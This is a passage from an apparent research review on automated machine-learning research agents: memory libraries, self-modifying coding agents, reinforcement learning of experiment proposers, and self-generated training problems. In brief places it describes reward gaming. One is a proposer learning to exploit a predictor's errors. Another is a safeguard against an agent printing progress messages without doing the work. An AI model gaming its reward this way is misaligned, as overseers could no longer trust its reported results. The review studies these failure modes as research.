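This is a borderline case. The lesson is in the model's weights, so it survives if someone deletes the log, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the model to solve one problem and explicitly do not aim for it to generalise. Fifty training steps on one GPU program might help the model with a similar program, or might narrow its ideas on other problems. The researchers also let a copy without this training make the same 25,600 attempts, so any advantage over that copy comes from better proposals for the problem the model trained on, rather than from more attempts.

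*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) presents a follow-up method that separates planning from coding. A small model learns during the search what to change in a solution, while a larger model with frozen weights writes the code. The small model is therefore learning to choose what to try, which is closer to research judgment, but this learning still serves only the current problem. Lin and colleagues instead train a proposer across many problems.

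### Deciding which experiments deserve the compute

Experimental Experience Modeling (EEM) uses memory to decide whether an experiment is worth running (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*). It turns an agent's log into a library of lessons. EEM first selects the attempts with informative outcomes, including failed and interrupted runs, and keeps a record of each. A language model then distils each record into a lesson that covers when the finding applies, what the evidence supports, and what it implies for allocating resources to future experiments.

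For the failed Muon experiment, the lesson's conditions would include that Nanochat's recipe already contained Muon, and its implication might be that similar variants need a strong reason before a full run. EEM also keeps the original record beside the lesson so the agent can check the evidence.

When the agent considers a new direction, EEM retrieves the relevant lessons and prompts the language model to assess whether they are enough to decide. If they are, the agent pursues, revises or rejects the direction. If they aren't, the model identifies the missing evidence and designs a pilot experiment of at most 120 seconds to obtain it. Lessons from both pilots and full experiments go into the library.

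Wei and colleagues tested EEM on 25 machine-learning research topics, with another language model as the judge. EEM scored 0.674, compared with 0.596 for AutoResearchClaw, the best of three rival systems using the same model. It also used 11.4% fewer tokens per topic. That figure covers the text the language model read and wrote, but not the computation used to run the experiments.

Removing parts of the system shows which ones mattered:

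| Version of EEM | Overall score | Code development |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.674 | 0.911 |
| Original records without distilled lessons | 0.649 | 0.874 |
| No pilot experiments | 0.565 | 0.798 |
| No library | 0.506 | 0.671 |

The library made the largest difference, but the original records alone, without any distilled lessons, provided about 85% of its benefit. The library also raised the score for code development, so some of the gain came from writing better code rather than choosing better experiments. Half the overall score depends on whether the agent's conclusions follow from its results, which is part of research judgment but doesn't measure whether the experiments were worth running.

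EEM's library of lessons starts empty on every topic. The lessons help with later decisions in the same project, but EEM does not show that judgment carries over to new problems. Wei and colleagues leave transfer between projects to future work and warn that lessons from one task could be harmful on another.

### Lessons written into the agent's own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does hold out problems. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, but it replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model, whose weights never change, and a program that gives the model tools. In each of 80 rounds, the system selects an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers that have produced few successors. That agent examines logs of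 its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own program. The system then tests the modified agent on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, while the original solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

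Zhang, Hu and colleagues then tested the finished agents in new settings. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. The agent developed on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the original's 20.0%. The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. An agent developed only on Python tasks did about as well in other programming languages as one developed on all of them.

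The improvements that carried over to problems the system had not seen were mostly better tools. The improved program could view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file. It also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one. These gains come from reusable code and more attempts, so they don't show that the agent had become better at judging which solution to try first. Fixing software is also a different task from deciding what to investigate.

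The original machine also relied on a fixed procedure, written by people, for turning test results into instructions about what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the system rewrite that procedure too, and the system added a lasting memory and a way to track its performance. Agents developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots were then used to produce better agents for grading mathematical solutions, a field the system had not practised in. Nearly all the benefit came from the part of the program that modifies agents, and very little from the part that had learned to do the original tasks. What carried over was therefore mainly a way of improving agents, though it still took the form of a program and was tested on tasks with fixed scoring.

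### Libraries meant to last

Some research agents are designed to carry written lessons from one project to the next. *AutoSci* (2026) describes a system that stores papers, experiments and feedback on submitted work for use in later projects. *EvoScientist* (2026) describes a system with two memories, one for promising and failed research directions and one for useful ways to process data and train models.

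A memory of past attempts needs a careful definition of failure. EvoScientist counts a proposal as failed if its coding agent cannot produce a working program within the budget. A good idea that is hard to implement would then go into the memory as a failed direction, and later projects might avoid it for no scientific reason.

Such mistakes can spread, because later findings build on earlier ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, points out that neither EvoScientist nor DeepScientist, a similar system, measures how well it recovers when a stored finding turns out to be wrong.

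The form of the lesson also matters. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) tested coding agents that shared memories from different kinds of programming. Complete logs of past attempts transferred less well than general lessons because they included details of the old task that could distract the agent. Some memories made performance worse. In EEM, the original records were almost as useful as the distilled lessons. These findings are compatible, since details that help an agent continue a project may mislead it on a different one.

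### A direct test

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, came close to running the full test. They gave five agents sequences of three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity use, classifying data or finding the formula behind a set of measurements, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The problems in a sequence shared some structure, but an agent could not simply reuse the solution to one on the next. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from problem to problem, while another started afresh each time.

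Besides the final score, they measured how early good solutions appeared. They tracked the best hidden-test score so far, counting it as zero before the first valid solution, and averaged it over the 30 minutes. If two agents both find an 80-point solution and never improve on it, one after 6 minutes and the other after 15, their averages are 64 and 40.

| Agent | Minutes to first valid solution, with memory / fresh | Gain in average over time | Gain in final score |
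|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 / 18.7 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 / 16.3 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7 / 11.1 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 / 8.5 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 / 9.2 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Every agent produced a valid solution sooner with memory than without it. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the best solutions of agents with memory scored an average of 24.0 points higher. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with a substantial gain, and almost all of it came from two of the nine groups of problems. Its average gain across the other seven was about 1.2 points.

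Memory did not help agents choose what to try after their first solution. When Qin and colleagues measured only the progress beyond that point, every agent improved slightly less with memory than without it. With memory, 29.9% of Opus 5's later valid attempts set a new best score, compared with 44.4% without it. These results show no sign of improved judgment, but they don't show that memory made the agents' choices worse, because a better first solution leaves less room for improvement.

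Much of the head start seems to have come from reusable code and fewer mistakes. On one forecasting problem, Sonnet 4.6 recognised the structure of the previous task, reused its whole training program and adjusted it to the new data. Its first solution beat the fresh copy's final one. Memory also reduced Sonnet's rate of failed attempts from 30.7% to 7.7%.

Qin and colleagues ran a further test on one sequence of energy-forecasting problems, starting every agent afresh to remove the advantage of saved code. Some agents received written cards summarising lessons from earlier experiments, either in the same sequence or in an unrelated one. Relevant cards raised Sonnet's final score by 14.7 points compared with no cards, and unrelated cards raised it by 14.9. GPT-5.4 gained 5.0 points with relevant cards and 4.8 with unrelated ones. Relevant cards made almost no difference to the final scores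 of the other two models tested. The cards may have helped by giving general advice or by prompting the agents to work more carefully, but their specific findings did not improve the final results.

Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four models. On a solar-power problem, an agent borrowed its cards' method of modelling a repeating cycle and then correcting the remaining errors. It checked the new data, found that the old cycle length did not fit, and changed it. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent with unrelated cards. By the end, the gap had narrowed, with errors of 0.41 and 0.48.

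On another problem, Sonnet followed its cards' recommendation to use a particular type of model and had a valid solution after 9.2 minutes, while a copy with unrelated cards took 21.4 minutes. But that copy explored more widely and finished with a lower error, 0.543 against 0.588. Sonnet's accurate memory of what had worked before saved time at the start but discouraged it from looking for something better.

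These results come mostly from a single pair of runs per problem, and a half-hour task allows only a few attempts. On one group of problems, Qin and colleagues varied the limit from 15 to 60 minutes, and the gain in the final score shrank as the fresh copy had more time to catch up. The evidence is mixed on whether memory helps more after a longer sequence of problems. On the artificial classification problems, four of the five agents gained more from memory on every later problem than on the first. But when GPT-5.4 faced a new forecasting problem after two, four or six earlier ones, experience improved its first solution in all three cases and its final solution in none.

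## Can training on experimental results teach an agent to propose better experiments?

Unlike a written memory, reinforcement learning changes the model that proposes experiments. In the strongest result so far, a trained model with 27 billion parameters proposed better changes to small language models than GPT-6 Sol, a leading general-purpose model. It also did so for a family of models that it had not trained on. In an earlier study, training raised the average quality of a model's ideas but not that of its best ones. These experiments test single proposals, which are only part of a researcher's work.

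### From a result to a change in the model

Lin and colleagues describe each decision as a state, a proposal and a gain. The state, *s* = (*e*, *h*), combines the task *e* with the history *h*, which lists experiments already run on that task and their results. The task specifies a model to improve, a training budget and a reference recipe. The proposal *a* is a change to the recipe. The gain is again *g* = *b* − *ℓ*, the reference loss minus the measured loss. Training aims to maximise the expected gain,

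*J*(*θ*) = E[*g*(*s*, *a*)],

where *θ* stands for the proposer's weights and the average covers many states and the proposals that the model makes in them.

Suppose the reference recipe reaches a validation loss of 1.300 and the proposer makes four proposals for the same state. These numbers are invented.

| Proposal | Measured loss | Gain | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the learning rate further at the end of training | 1.285 | +0.015 | +0.020 |
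| Move a normalisation layer | 1.302 | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| Double the batch size | 1.310 | −0.010 | −0.005 |
| Replace the attention mechanism | 1.323 | −0.023 | −0.018 |

The average gain is −0.005. Subtracting it from a proposal's gain gives the group-relative advantage, which for the first proposal is 0.015 − (−0.005) = 0.020. The further an advantage is from zero, the more the update changes the proposal's probability. Moving the normalisation layer becomes slightly more probable even though it made the model worse, because its gain was still above the average. If the proposer improves and the average rises above that change's gain, the same change will have a negative advantage.

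Many versions of the algorithm also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is about 0.0138, so the advantages become 1.45, 0.22, −0.36 and −1.31. The division puts tasks with large and small gains on the same scale, but it also makes a group whose gains differ only through noise count as much as a group with real differences. Lin and colleagues omit the division and scale the rewards separately for each task.

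Every word of a proposal receives the same advantage, so if a proposal combines a helpful change with a harmful one, its result makes both more probable or both less probable. The algorithm can only separate their effects by comparing many proposals, which is one reason it needs so many results.

### Slow experiments and broken code

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model to write solutions to data-science competitions from the website Kaggle, using each solution's score as the reward. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the model towards solutions that ran quickly, even when slower ones scored higher.

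The cause was the way results reached the learning algorithm. Many copies of the agent ran code in parallel, and the algorithm updated the weights as results came in. In a period *T*, it receives about

*n* = *π* × *T* / *Δt*

results for a given solution, where *π* is the probability that the model proposes the solution and *Δt* is the time it takes to run. If one solution takes a second, another takes 100 seconds, and the model is equally likely to propose either, the fast one supplies a hundred times as many results. On one text-classification task, the model settled on a simple statistical method that ran in under a second.

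Yang and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each update by *Δt*, which cancels the *Δt* in the formula. The model then found slower methods that scored higher. Running times still tended to fall as training went on, so some preference for fast solutions remained. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) describes a method that instead maximises reward per unit of time and penalises each action for the time it takes. This deliberately favours experiments that justify their running time, unlike the accidental preference for speed that the earlier correction was meant to remove.

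Broken code caused another problem. A program that fails while saving its answers is nearly right, but it scores the same as one that cannot load the data. Yang and colleagues had an unchanged copy of the original model insert print statements into each program to show how far it ran. A complete failure earned −10, each completed stage added 0.1, and a working program earned its actual score. They did not let the agent in training insert these statements, because it might have learned to print the messages without doing the work.

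In 8 of 12 competitions, the trained 3-billion-parameter model beat much larger models that had received no further training. Its scores were on average 22% better than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, Yang and colleagues chose competitions where the small model could already produce a valid solution. They also trained a separate copy for each competition, so the results don't show whether experience from one helps with another.

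In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on nine machine-learning tasks and tested it on three of those and ten new ones. It outperformed an agent built on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

Running a complete project for every update would have taken hours. Liu and colleagues instead collected projects by another agent, started the model from a point partway through one of them, and had it take a single step. An invalid action or a program error earned −1. Reading a file, or running out of memory, earned 0. A successful edit earned

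(*m*_new − *m*_old) / (*m*_best − *m*_start),

where *m* is the task's measure of success, *m*_start is the baseline score and *m*_best is the best human score. If the baseline accuracy is 60%, the best human accuracy is 90%, and an edit raises accuracy from 75% to 78%, the reward is 3/30, or 0.1.

In this example, the penalty for an error is ten times the reward for a useful edit, so training strongly favors writing code that runs, a skill that would help on almost any new task. Because the same model chooses the changes and writes the code, its success on new tasks may come as much from more reliable programming as from better choices.

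### Better average ideas without better best ideas

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, separated choosing an experiment from coding it. One model described an idea in words, and an automated system wrote the code, ran it on GPUs and returned the score. Only the model that proposed ideas learned from the results.

The model worked on two problems. In the pre-training problem, it had to improve the recipe for training a 124-million-parameter language model from scratch. In the post-training problem, it had to improve a reinforcement-learning method that teaches an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems.

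Si and colleagues first tried evolutionary search, which leaves the proposing model's weights unchanged. The model generated 50 or 80 ideas per round. After the first round, it based some of them on earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to differ from those it had already tried. The table shows the best results within ten rounds.

| | Post-training: accuracy | Pre-training: minutes to reach the target loss |
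|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 |
| Best idea from search | 69.4% | 19.7 |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 |

The search matched the best post-training result from students on a Stanford course, but its pre-training result remained far behind the leader of a public contest. Seeing experimental results helped GPT-5, which found better ideas over three rounds of search than when it generated the same number without feedback. Most models soon stopped improving, though, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the rounds continued.

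Si and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model on the same two problems. On post-training, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%. On pre-training, the average reward (1 divided by the validation loss) rose from 0.194 to 0.246. The score of the best idea in each round showed no clear upward trend on either problem.

Even the average gains may be a poor measure of idea quality, because an idea that failed to run received a reward of zero. The baseline's pre-training loss was 3.255, which corresponds to a reward of 0.307. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, the rise in average reward from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean the share of ideas that ran had increased from 63% to 80%. The model could have achieved much of its improvement by proposing changes that were easier to code.

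The model's proposals also became much narrower. At the start of pre-training, 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of either replacing one normalisation method with another or averaging model weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model's reasoning before each idea also became shorter. Early in training, ideas that followed long reasoning had more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated.

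The reward explains much of this. The best pre-training idea from the evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141, or a reward of 0.318, which is only 0.011 above the baseline. An idea that fails to run gets zero, which is 0.307 below the baseline. An idea as good as the search's best would therefore have to run more than 96% of the time to match the average reward of a trivial change that always runs and performs at the baseline. Training to maximise average reward should favour the trivial change, even though a researcher would accept many failures for one large improvement.

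The narrowing also perpetuates itself. Once two ideas fill most of a batch, the model rarely proposes anything else, and the algorithm cannot reinforce an idea that never appears. Si and colleagues tried showing the model its earlier attempts, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas. They saw no clear benefit early in training and stopped those runs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method targets the same conflict between the average and the maximum by giving most weight to the best attempts, but they designed it to find one good solution.

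### Predictions as rewards

Lin and colleagues' method, LM2LM, trains a proposer on many tasks. The proposer's reward comes from a research world model's predictions, so most proposals don't need a training run.

The proposer is Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The predictor is GPT-6 Sol, with frozen weights. Before training, Lin and colleagues run 100 experiments on the 40 training tasks and give the predictor the records to read. The proposer then makes eight proposals for each state, the predictor estimates their gains, and the update uses the group-relative advantages. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, writes the code for the proposals that Lin and colleagues do run.

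Several features of the reward discourage the kind of narrowing that Si and colleagues saw. A proposal that repeats an earlier experiment ranks below every valid new one, and a proposal that nobody could implement gets the lowest reward. Valid proposals earn a small bonus if few others in the group use the same kind of change. Lin and colleagues also divide predicted gains by a typical value for the task and limit the result to between -6 and 6, so that one extreme prediction cannot dominate training.

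The main danger is that the proposer learns to exploit the predictor's mistakes. When the predictor overrates a type of change, training makes the proposer suggest that type more often. The proposals may then become unlike anything in the predictor's records, making its estimates less reliable as the proposer comes to depend on them.

LM2LM therefore pauses three times during training to run some of the proposals that the predictor rates highest. The real results are added to the predictor's records, and training resumes. The three pauses add 100 experiments to the original 100. Choosing the highest-rated proposals focuses the expensive runs on the changes that training is about to reinforce.

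One proposed change to NanoChat, the small language model from the earlier Muon example, altered how many tokens the model processed before each weight update. The initial predictor estimated the change's reward at between 0.7 and 1.25, but its real reward was about −1.46. Without corrections, the share of NanoChat proposals in training that contained the change rose from about 30% to 79%. The first correction in LM2LM included real runs of seven proposals with the change, and five did worse than the reference recipe. The predictor then reversed its estimate, and the share fell to 8%.

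Lin and colleagues also measured how often the predictor correctly identified the better of two proposals for the same state. Without corrections, its accuracy fell from 0.72 early in training to 0.37 at the end of an extended run, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. With corrections, it was still 0.61. Part of that difference could have come from the two proposers making different proposals, so Lin and colleagues also scored LM2LM's final proposals using only the original 100 records. Accuracy was 0.44, which shows that the added records raised it.

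The choice of which proposals to run also affected the outcome. When Lin and colleagues chose proposals at random, one experiment replaced part of a model's attention mechanism and happened to improve results on its training task. The predictor began to favour this change, which eventually appeared in 53% of the proposals for new tasks in that model's family, where it worsened results on average. A single record can have this much influence when the predictor has only one or two hundred of them.

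### Results on new tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the proposers on ten tasks kept out of training. Each proposer made four proposals for each of 78 states, and the researchers tested every valid proposal with a real training run. Most of the states involved autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time. The table gives the results for these states in thousandths of a bit per byte.

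| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four proposals | Proposals that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 11.39 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records to read | 4.04 | 16.54 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records to read | 6.15 | 11.27 | 29.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all recorded proposals | −12.19 | 5.51 | 71.5% |
| Fine-tuned on successful proposals only | −22.95 | 9.69 | 66.5% |
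| LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 39.2% |

LM2LM also came first on diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens over several steps. Its average gain there was 0.0710 nats per token (nats are another unit of prediction error), compared with 0.0494 for the runner-up.

The improvement is too large to be random variation between training runs. On the autoregressive tasks, LM2LM's average gain was about seven times the standard deviation between repeated runs of the reference recipe. Training also roughly doubled the gain from the best of four proposals, so it did more than make the proposer cautious. Si and colleagues looked for improvement in the best of 128 or 256 ideas, which is a harder test. Their model also trained on one problem at a time, while LM2LM's proposer trained on many tasks and histories.

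Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, failed with a few hundred records. The records contained useful information, because the untrained model made much better proposals when it could read them. But imitation makes every example more probable without comparing it with the alternatives. Only 114 of the 300 recorded proposals had produced a gain, so a model that imitated all of them was mostly copying failures. A model trained only on the successes, of which there were 76 for autoregressive models, did even worse on average.

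Lin and colleagues then tested transfer to an unfamiliar model family by training a new proposer after removing every Qwen3 experiment from both its training data and the predictor's records. On Qwen3 tasks, the new proposer's average gain was 53.72, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records from the other families. The new proposer beat GPT-6 Sol in 62.5% of the states, so its higher average came partly from very large gains in some states.

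This is good evidence that the training transferred, but it comes from only 12 states on two tasks, and the Qwen3 models used the same training data and evaluation as two of the families that remained in training. Qwen3 was also an unusually favourable case. In the main test, its 12 states supplied about four-fifths of LM2LM's total gain on the 60 autoregressive states. Without them, LM2LM's average falls from 17.06 to 4.42, and GPT-6 Sol's falls to 3.09. On NanoChat, LM2LM's proposals made results slightly worse on average, and GPT-6 Sol with 300 records did better.

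### What experimental records add to prediction

LM2LM depends on a language model being able to learn from experimental records, including records from other settings. Wang and colleagues tested this with 2,653 experiments from nine settings, which covered pre-training, post-training and how fast a finished model runs. Claude Opus 5 made the predictions.

Records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73 across five groups of pre-training experiments. The correlation improved in all five groups, but the confidence interval included zero in two. Wang and colleagues have not tested whether records from pre-training help predict results in post-training, where the experiments differ much more.

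Better predictions also led to better choices. When the model picked three of sixteen candidates, giving it records from other settings roughly halved the average gap between the best candidate available and the best one picked. The gap didn't shrink on Marin, one of the five pre-training settings. Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer search, in which the model made 24 choices over eight rounds and saw each result before the next round. The best gain was 11.6% higher when the model started with records from other settings, and 15.8% higher with records from the same setting. These are averages over only five simulations, and the model chose from a prepared list rather than proposing its own experiments.

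In one setting, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models as predictors. The weakest model with records from that setting ranked experiments slightly better than the strongest model without them, with a correlation of 0.64 against 0.62. Adding records also helped Opus 5 more than extra reasoning did. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level increased it to 0.89.

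Records from other settings seem to help a model judge proposals more than they help it make proposals. Such records raised Opus 5's rank correlation on Qwen3 experiments from 0.74 to 0.82. In Lin and colleagues' test, records from other families barely improved GPT-6 Sol's proposals for Qwen3, from 20.19 to 21.63. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern holds, it would explain how GPT-6 Sol could train a proposer that outperformed it, since GPT-6 Sol only had to recognise good proposals.

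Some of LM2LM's judgment came from GPT-6 Sol, which already knew a great deal about training language models before it read any records and passed some of that knowledge to the proposer through its rewards. Every version of LM2LM that Lin and colleagues compared gave the predictor at least 100 records, so the results don't show how well training would have worked without any. Choosing experiments during training gave a modest improvement. LM2LM's average gain was 17.06, compared with 14.76 for a version that used the same number of real runs but collected them all before training.

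### How much judgment the proposer acquired

The best sign of judgment is that LM2LM's proposer learned to make different suggestions for different models. One available change was an optimizer of the same type as Muon. During training, its share of the proposals for OLMo-3, another family of small models, rose from 7% to 78%, while its share for NanoChat, which already used Muon, fell to zero. Both shifts matched where the change was useful. On new tasks, it improved 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals that included it, but it did substantial harm on NanoChat when the untrained model proposed it.

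However, the training experiments and every proposer in the test drew on the same library of possible changes. A proposal could combine changes, choose new numerical values and, for some settings, introduce a new variant. The new tasks differed from the training tasks mainly in model size, training length or model family. A proposer could therefore do well by learning which items in the library suit which kinds of model. Experienced researchers have this kind of knowledge and it is useful, but it may not help with types of change outside the library.

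The models in these tests were also small, with 115 million to 486 million parameters. The proposer read a history of earlier experiments and suggested the next one, but it never had to build on its own results over a whole project. Its reward depended mainly on the predicted gain from that one experiment, so it had no incentive to propose experiments that would probably fail but be informative.

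Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested complete research projects. Such a test would have to compare the trained and untrained proposers over many rounds, with each choosing its own experiments and deciding when to abandon an approach. It would still not test the choice of problem, because the task, reference recipe and measure of success are all fixed before the proposer starts.

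## Can agents set themselves the research problems they learn from?

Models can write exercises that make them better at coding and mathematics, and some now write machine-learning tasks for other agents to train on. The evidence so far shows improvement at solving problems and writing useful exercises, but not that an agent can learn this way to choose questions worth researching.

Reinforcement learning needs many problems, and human-written research tasks are scarce. Lin and colleagues trained their proposer on 40 tasks, and Liu and colleagues used nine. A problem also stops being useful once the agent solves it every time, because all its attempts then earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and those attempts no longer change the weights. An agent that wrote its own problems could replace them as it improved. It would also practise choosing problems, a part of research judgment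 that Lin and colleagues' training leaves out.

A good self-set problem is one the agent can solve at least some of the time but has not mastered. The answer must also be checkable, and the problem must be worth solving. Measuring how the loss changes when the batch size rises from 64 to 65 is easy to check but pointless. Explaining why large networks generalise well would be valuable, but no program can score the explanation. An agent can estimate a problem's difficulty by attempting it several times, but it can't tell from those attempts whether the answer matters.

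### Rewarding problems that teach something

Suppose a solver attempts each proposed task eight times and succeeds in a fraction *s* of the attempts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, give the model that proposed the task a learnability reward:

*r* = 1 − *s* if 0 < *s* < 1, and *r* = 0 if *s* is 0 or 1.

| Successes in eight attempts | Success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
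| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.875 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 |

The reward is zero for tasks that the solver always or never solves, because it can't learn from them. It is highest for tasks that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The reward is the same whether such a task is hard because it is instructive or because it is needlessly convoluted.

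Tasks with the same success rate can also differ in how much a solver learns from them. A learning-progress reward measures that improvement. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes one such method, SOAR, which trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed problems and then tests the copy on separate reference problems. If one group raises the copy's accuracy from 40% to 43% and another leaves it at 40%, the groups receive rewards of 0.03 and 0, even if the solver had succeeded on half the tasks in each. The extra training takes a lot of compute. In a reimplementation, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours.

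*CompassPlay* proposes a cheaper estimate based on gradients, which show how a small change in the solver's weights would affect its error. The method computes one gradient for the proposed task, *g*, and another for the reference problems, *g*_ref. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

*r* = (*g* · *g*_ref) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*g*_ref‖).

A small training step on the task should also reduce the error on the reference problems if the value is positive, and increase it if the value is negative. With this reward, 200 training steps took 95 GPU-hours.

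Even the simpler learnability reward would take a lot of compute for a research agent. If each attempt were one experiment that took 45 GPU-hours, as in Lin and colleagues' example, scoring one proposed problem with eight attempts would take 360 GPU-hours.

### From obstacle courses to interesting tasks

The idea of developing problems and solvers together predates today's language models. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) presented an algorithm that created obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while training agents to cross them. It could change both the type and difficulty of the obstacles, and the solution to one course could become a stepping stone to a harder one. They hoped this process could keep producing new abilities without limit. *Enhanced POET* (2020) has the same aim but says the original struggled to balance creativity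 with optimisation.

POET worked within one kind of problem. An algorithm that can write any kind of task will find endless tasks that are learnable but pointless. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using a language model to pick out the interesting tasks. People find interestingness hard to define, but a model trained on large amounts of human writing may have learned what they mean by it.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model sees a few related earlier tasks and writes a new task and its environment as code. A later check compares the new task with the most similar ones in an archive to judge whether it is interesting, for example because it is surprising or worthwhile. The check is separate because the whole archive won't fit in the model's prompt, and because models often judge a solution more easily than they produce one. The design imitates researchers, who draw on a few earlier works for an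 idea and then search the literature to see whether it is new.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues trained one language model as both a proposer, which wrote small programming puzzles, and a solver, which answered them. Each puzzle involved a program, an input and the program's output. In some puzzles the solver had to predict the output, and in others it had to find an input that would give a stated output. In a third type, it saw some inputs and outputs and a short hint, and had to write a program that also worked on hidden examples.

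Python checked both the proposed problems and the solver's answers. It ran each proposed program and rejected any that crashed, used restricted packages or gave different outputs on two runs. The output of a valid program became the answer key, so nobody had to write one. When the solver had to find an input, any input that produced the right output counted.

Training started from a single example program that returned its input. For each new puzzle, the proposer received a few earlier ones and had to write something different. The proposer's reward for learnability and the solver's reward for correct answers updated the same weights.

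With this method, a coding model with 7 billion parameters improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics benchmarks, even though all its puzzles involved code. Overall, it averaged 1.8 points more than the best comparable model, which had trained on about 57,000 human-selected problems. Several models trained on mathematics problems still did better at mathematics. The "zero" in the method's name refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned to program from human-written text.

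Most of the gain came from practice at solving puzzles. The full method raised a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model's overall average by 7.0 points. When Zhao and colleagues stopped rewarding the proposer and trained only the solver, the gain was still 5.6 points. Hiding the earlier puzzles from the proposer reduced the gain more, to 4.0 points, possibly because the new puzzles were less varied.

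*CompassPlay* reports a similar comparison on a coding model:

| Training | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Proposer also rewarded for difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Proposer also rewarded for learning progress | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The learning-progress reward compared each puzzle with 32 mathematics problems from an existing dataset, so part of its advantage came from information about what the solver should eventually be good at. The solver-only version ran only once, and the mathematics scores varied by a few points between runs.

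These puzzles are very different from research problems. Zhao and colleagues excluded programs with random outputs to simplify checking, and told the proposer to keep running times under 10 seconds. A typical machine-learning experiment starts from random weights and runs for minutes or hours, so it would fail both requirements.

### Synthetic research tasks

Two projects from 2026 generated many machine-learning tasks, trained agents on them, and tested the agents on established benchmarks. The first, *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026), had GPT-5 suggest 1,000 topics, such as detecting anomalies in tables, and propose a task and a dataset for each. If a task needed data, a search of Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, had to find a real dataset similar to the one GPT-5 had named. GPT-5 then wrote a baseline solution and a scoring script, attempted the task,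 and repaired or rewrote the code if anything failed.

This process produced 555 working tasks. GPT-5 only had to show that each task ran and returned a score, so the set includes 195 tasks on which it never beat the baseline in up to 256 attempts.

Cai and colleagues then trained smaller models to imitate GPT-5's attempts. Average scores on MLGym, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, rose by between 5.7% and 9.1%, depending on model size. On another benchmark, MLAgentBench, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.126 to 0.420, although its scores varied widely between runs. The trained models were less likely to get stuck repeating edits that didn't work. The best results came from imitating only the attempts that beat the baseline, so the 195 hardest tasks contributed nothing. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that imitation doesn't directly train exploration or novelty.

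Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, made tasks small enough for reinforcement learning. For each of 60 starting tasks based on Kaggle competitions, a language model extracted the underlying structure, moved it to a new subject and invented a hidden rule linking the data to the answers. A task about classifying animal photographs might become one about road damage, where the proportion of edge pixels in an image determines the severity. Another model wrote code to generate between 50 and 200 examples that followed the rule.

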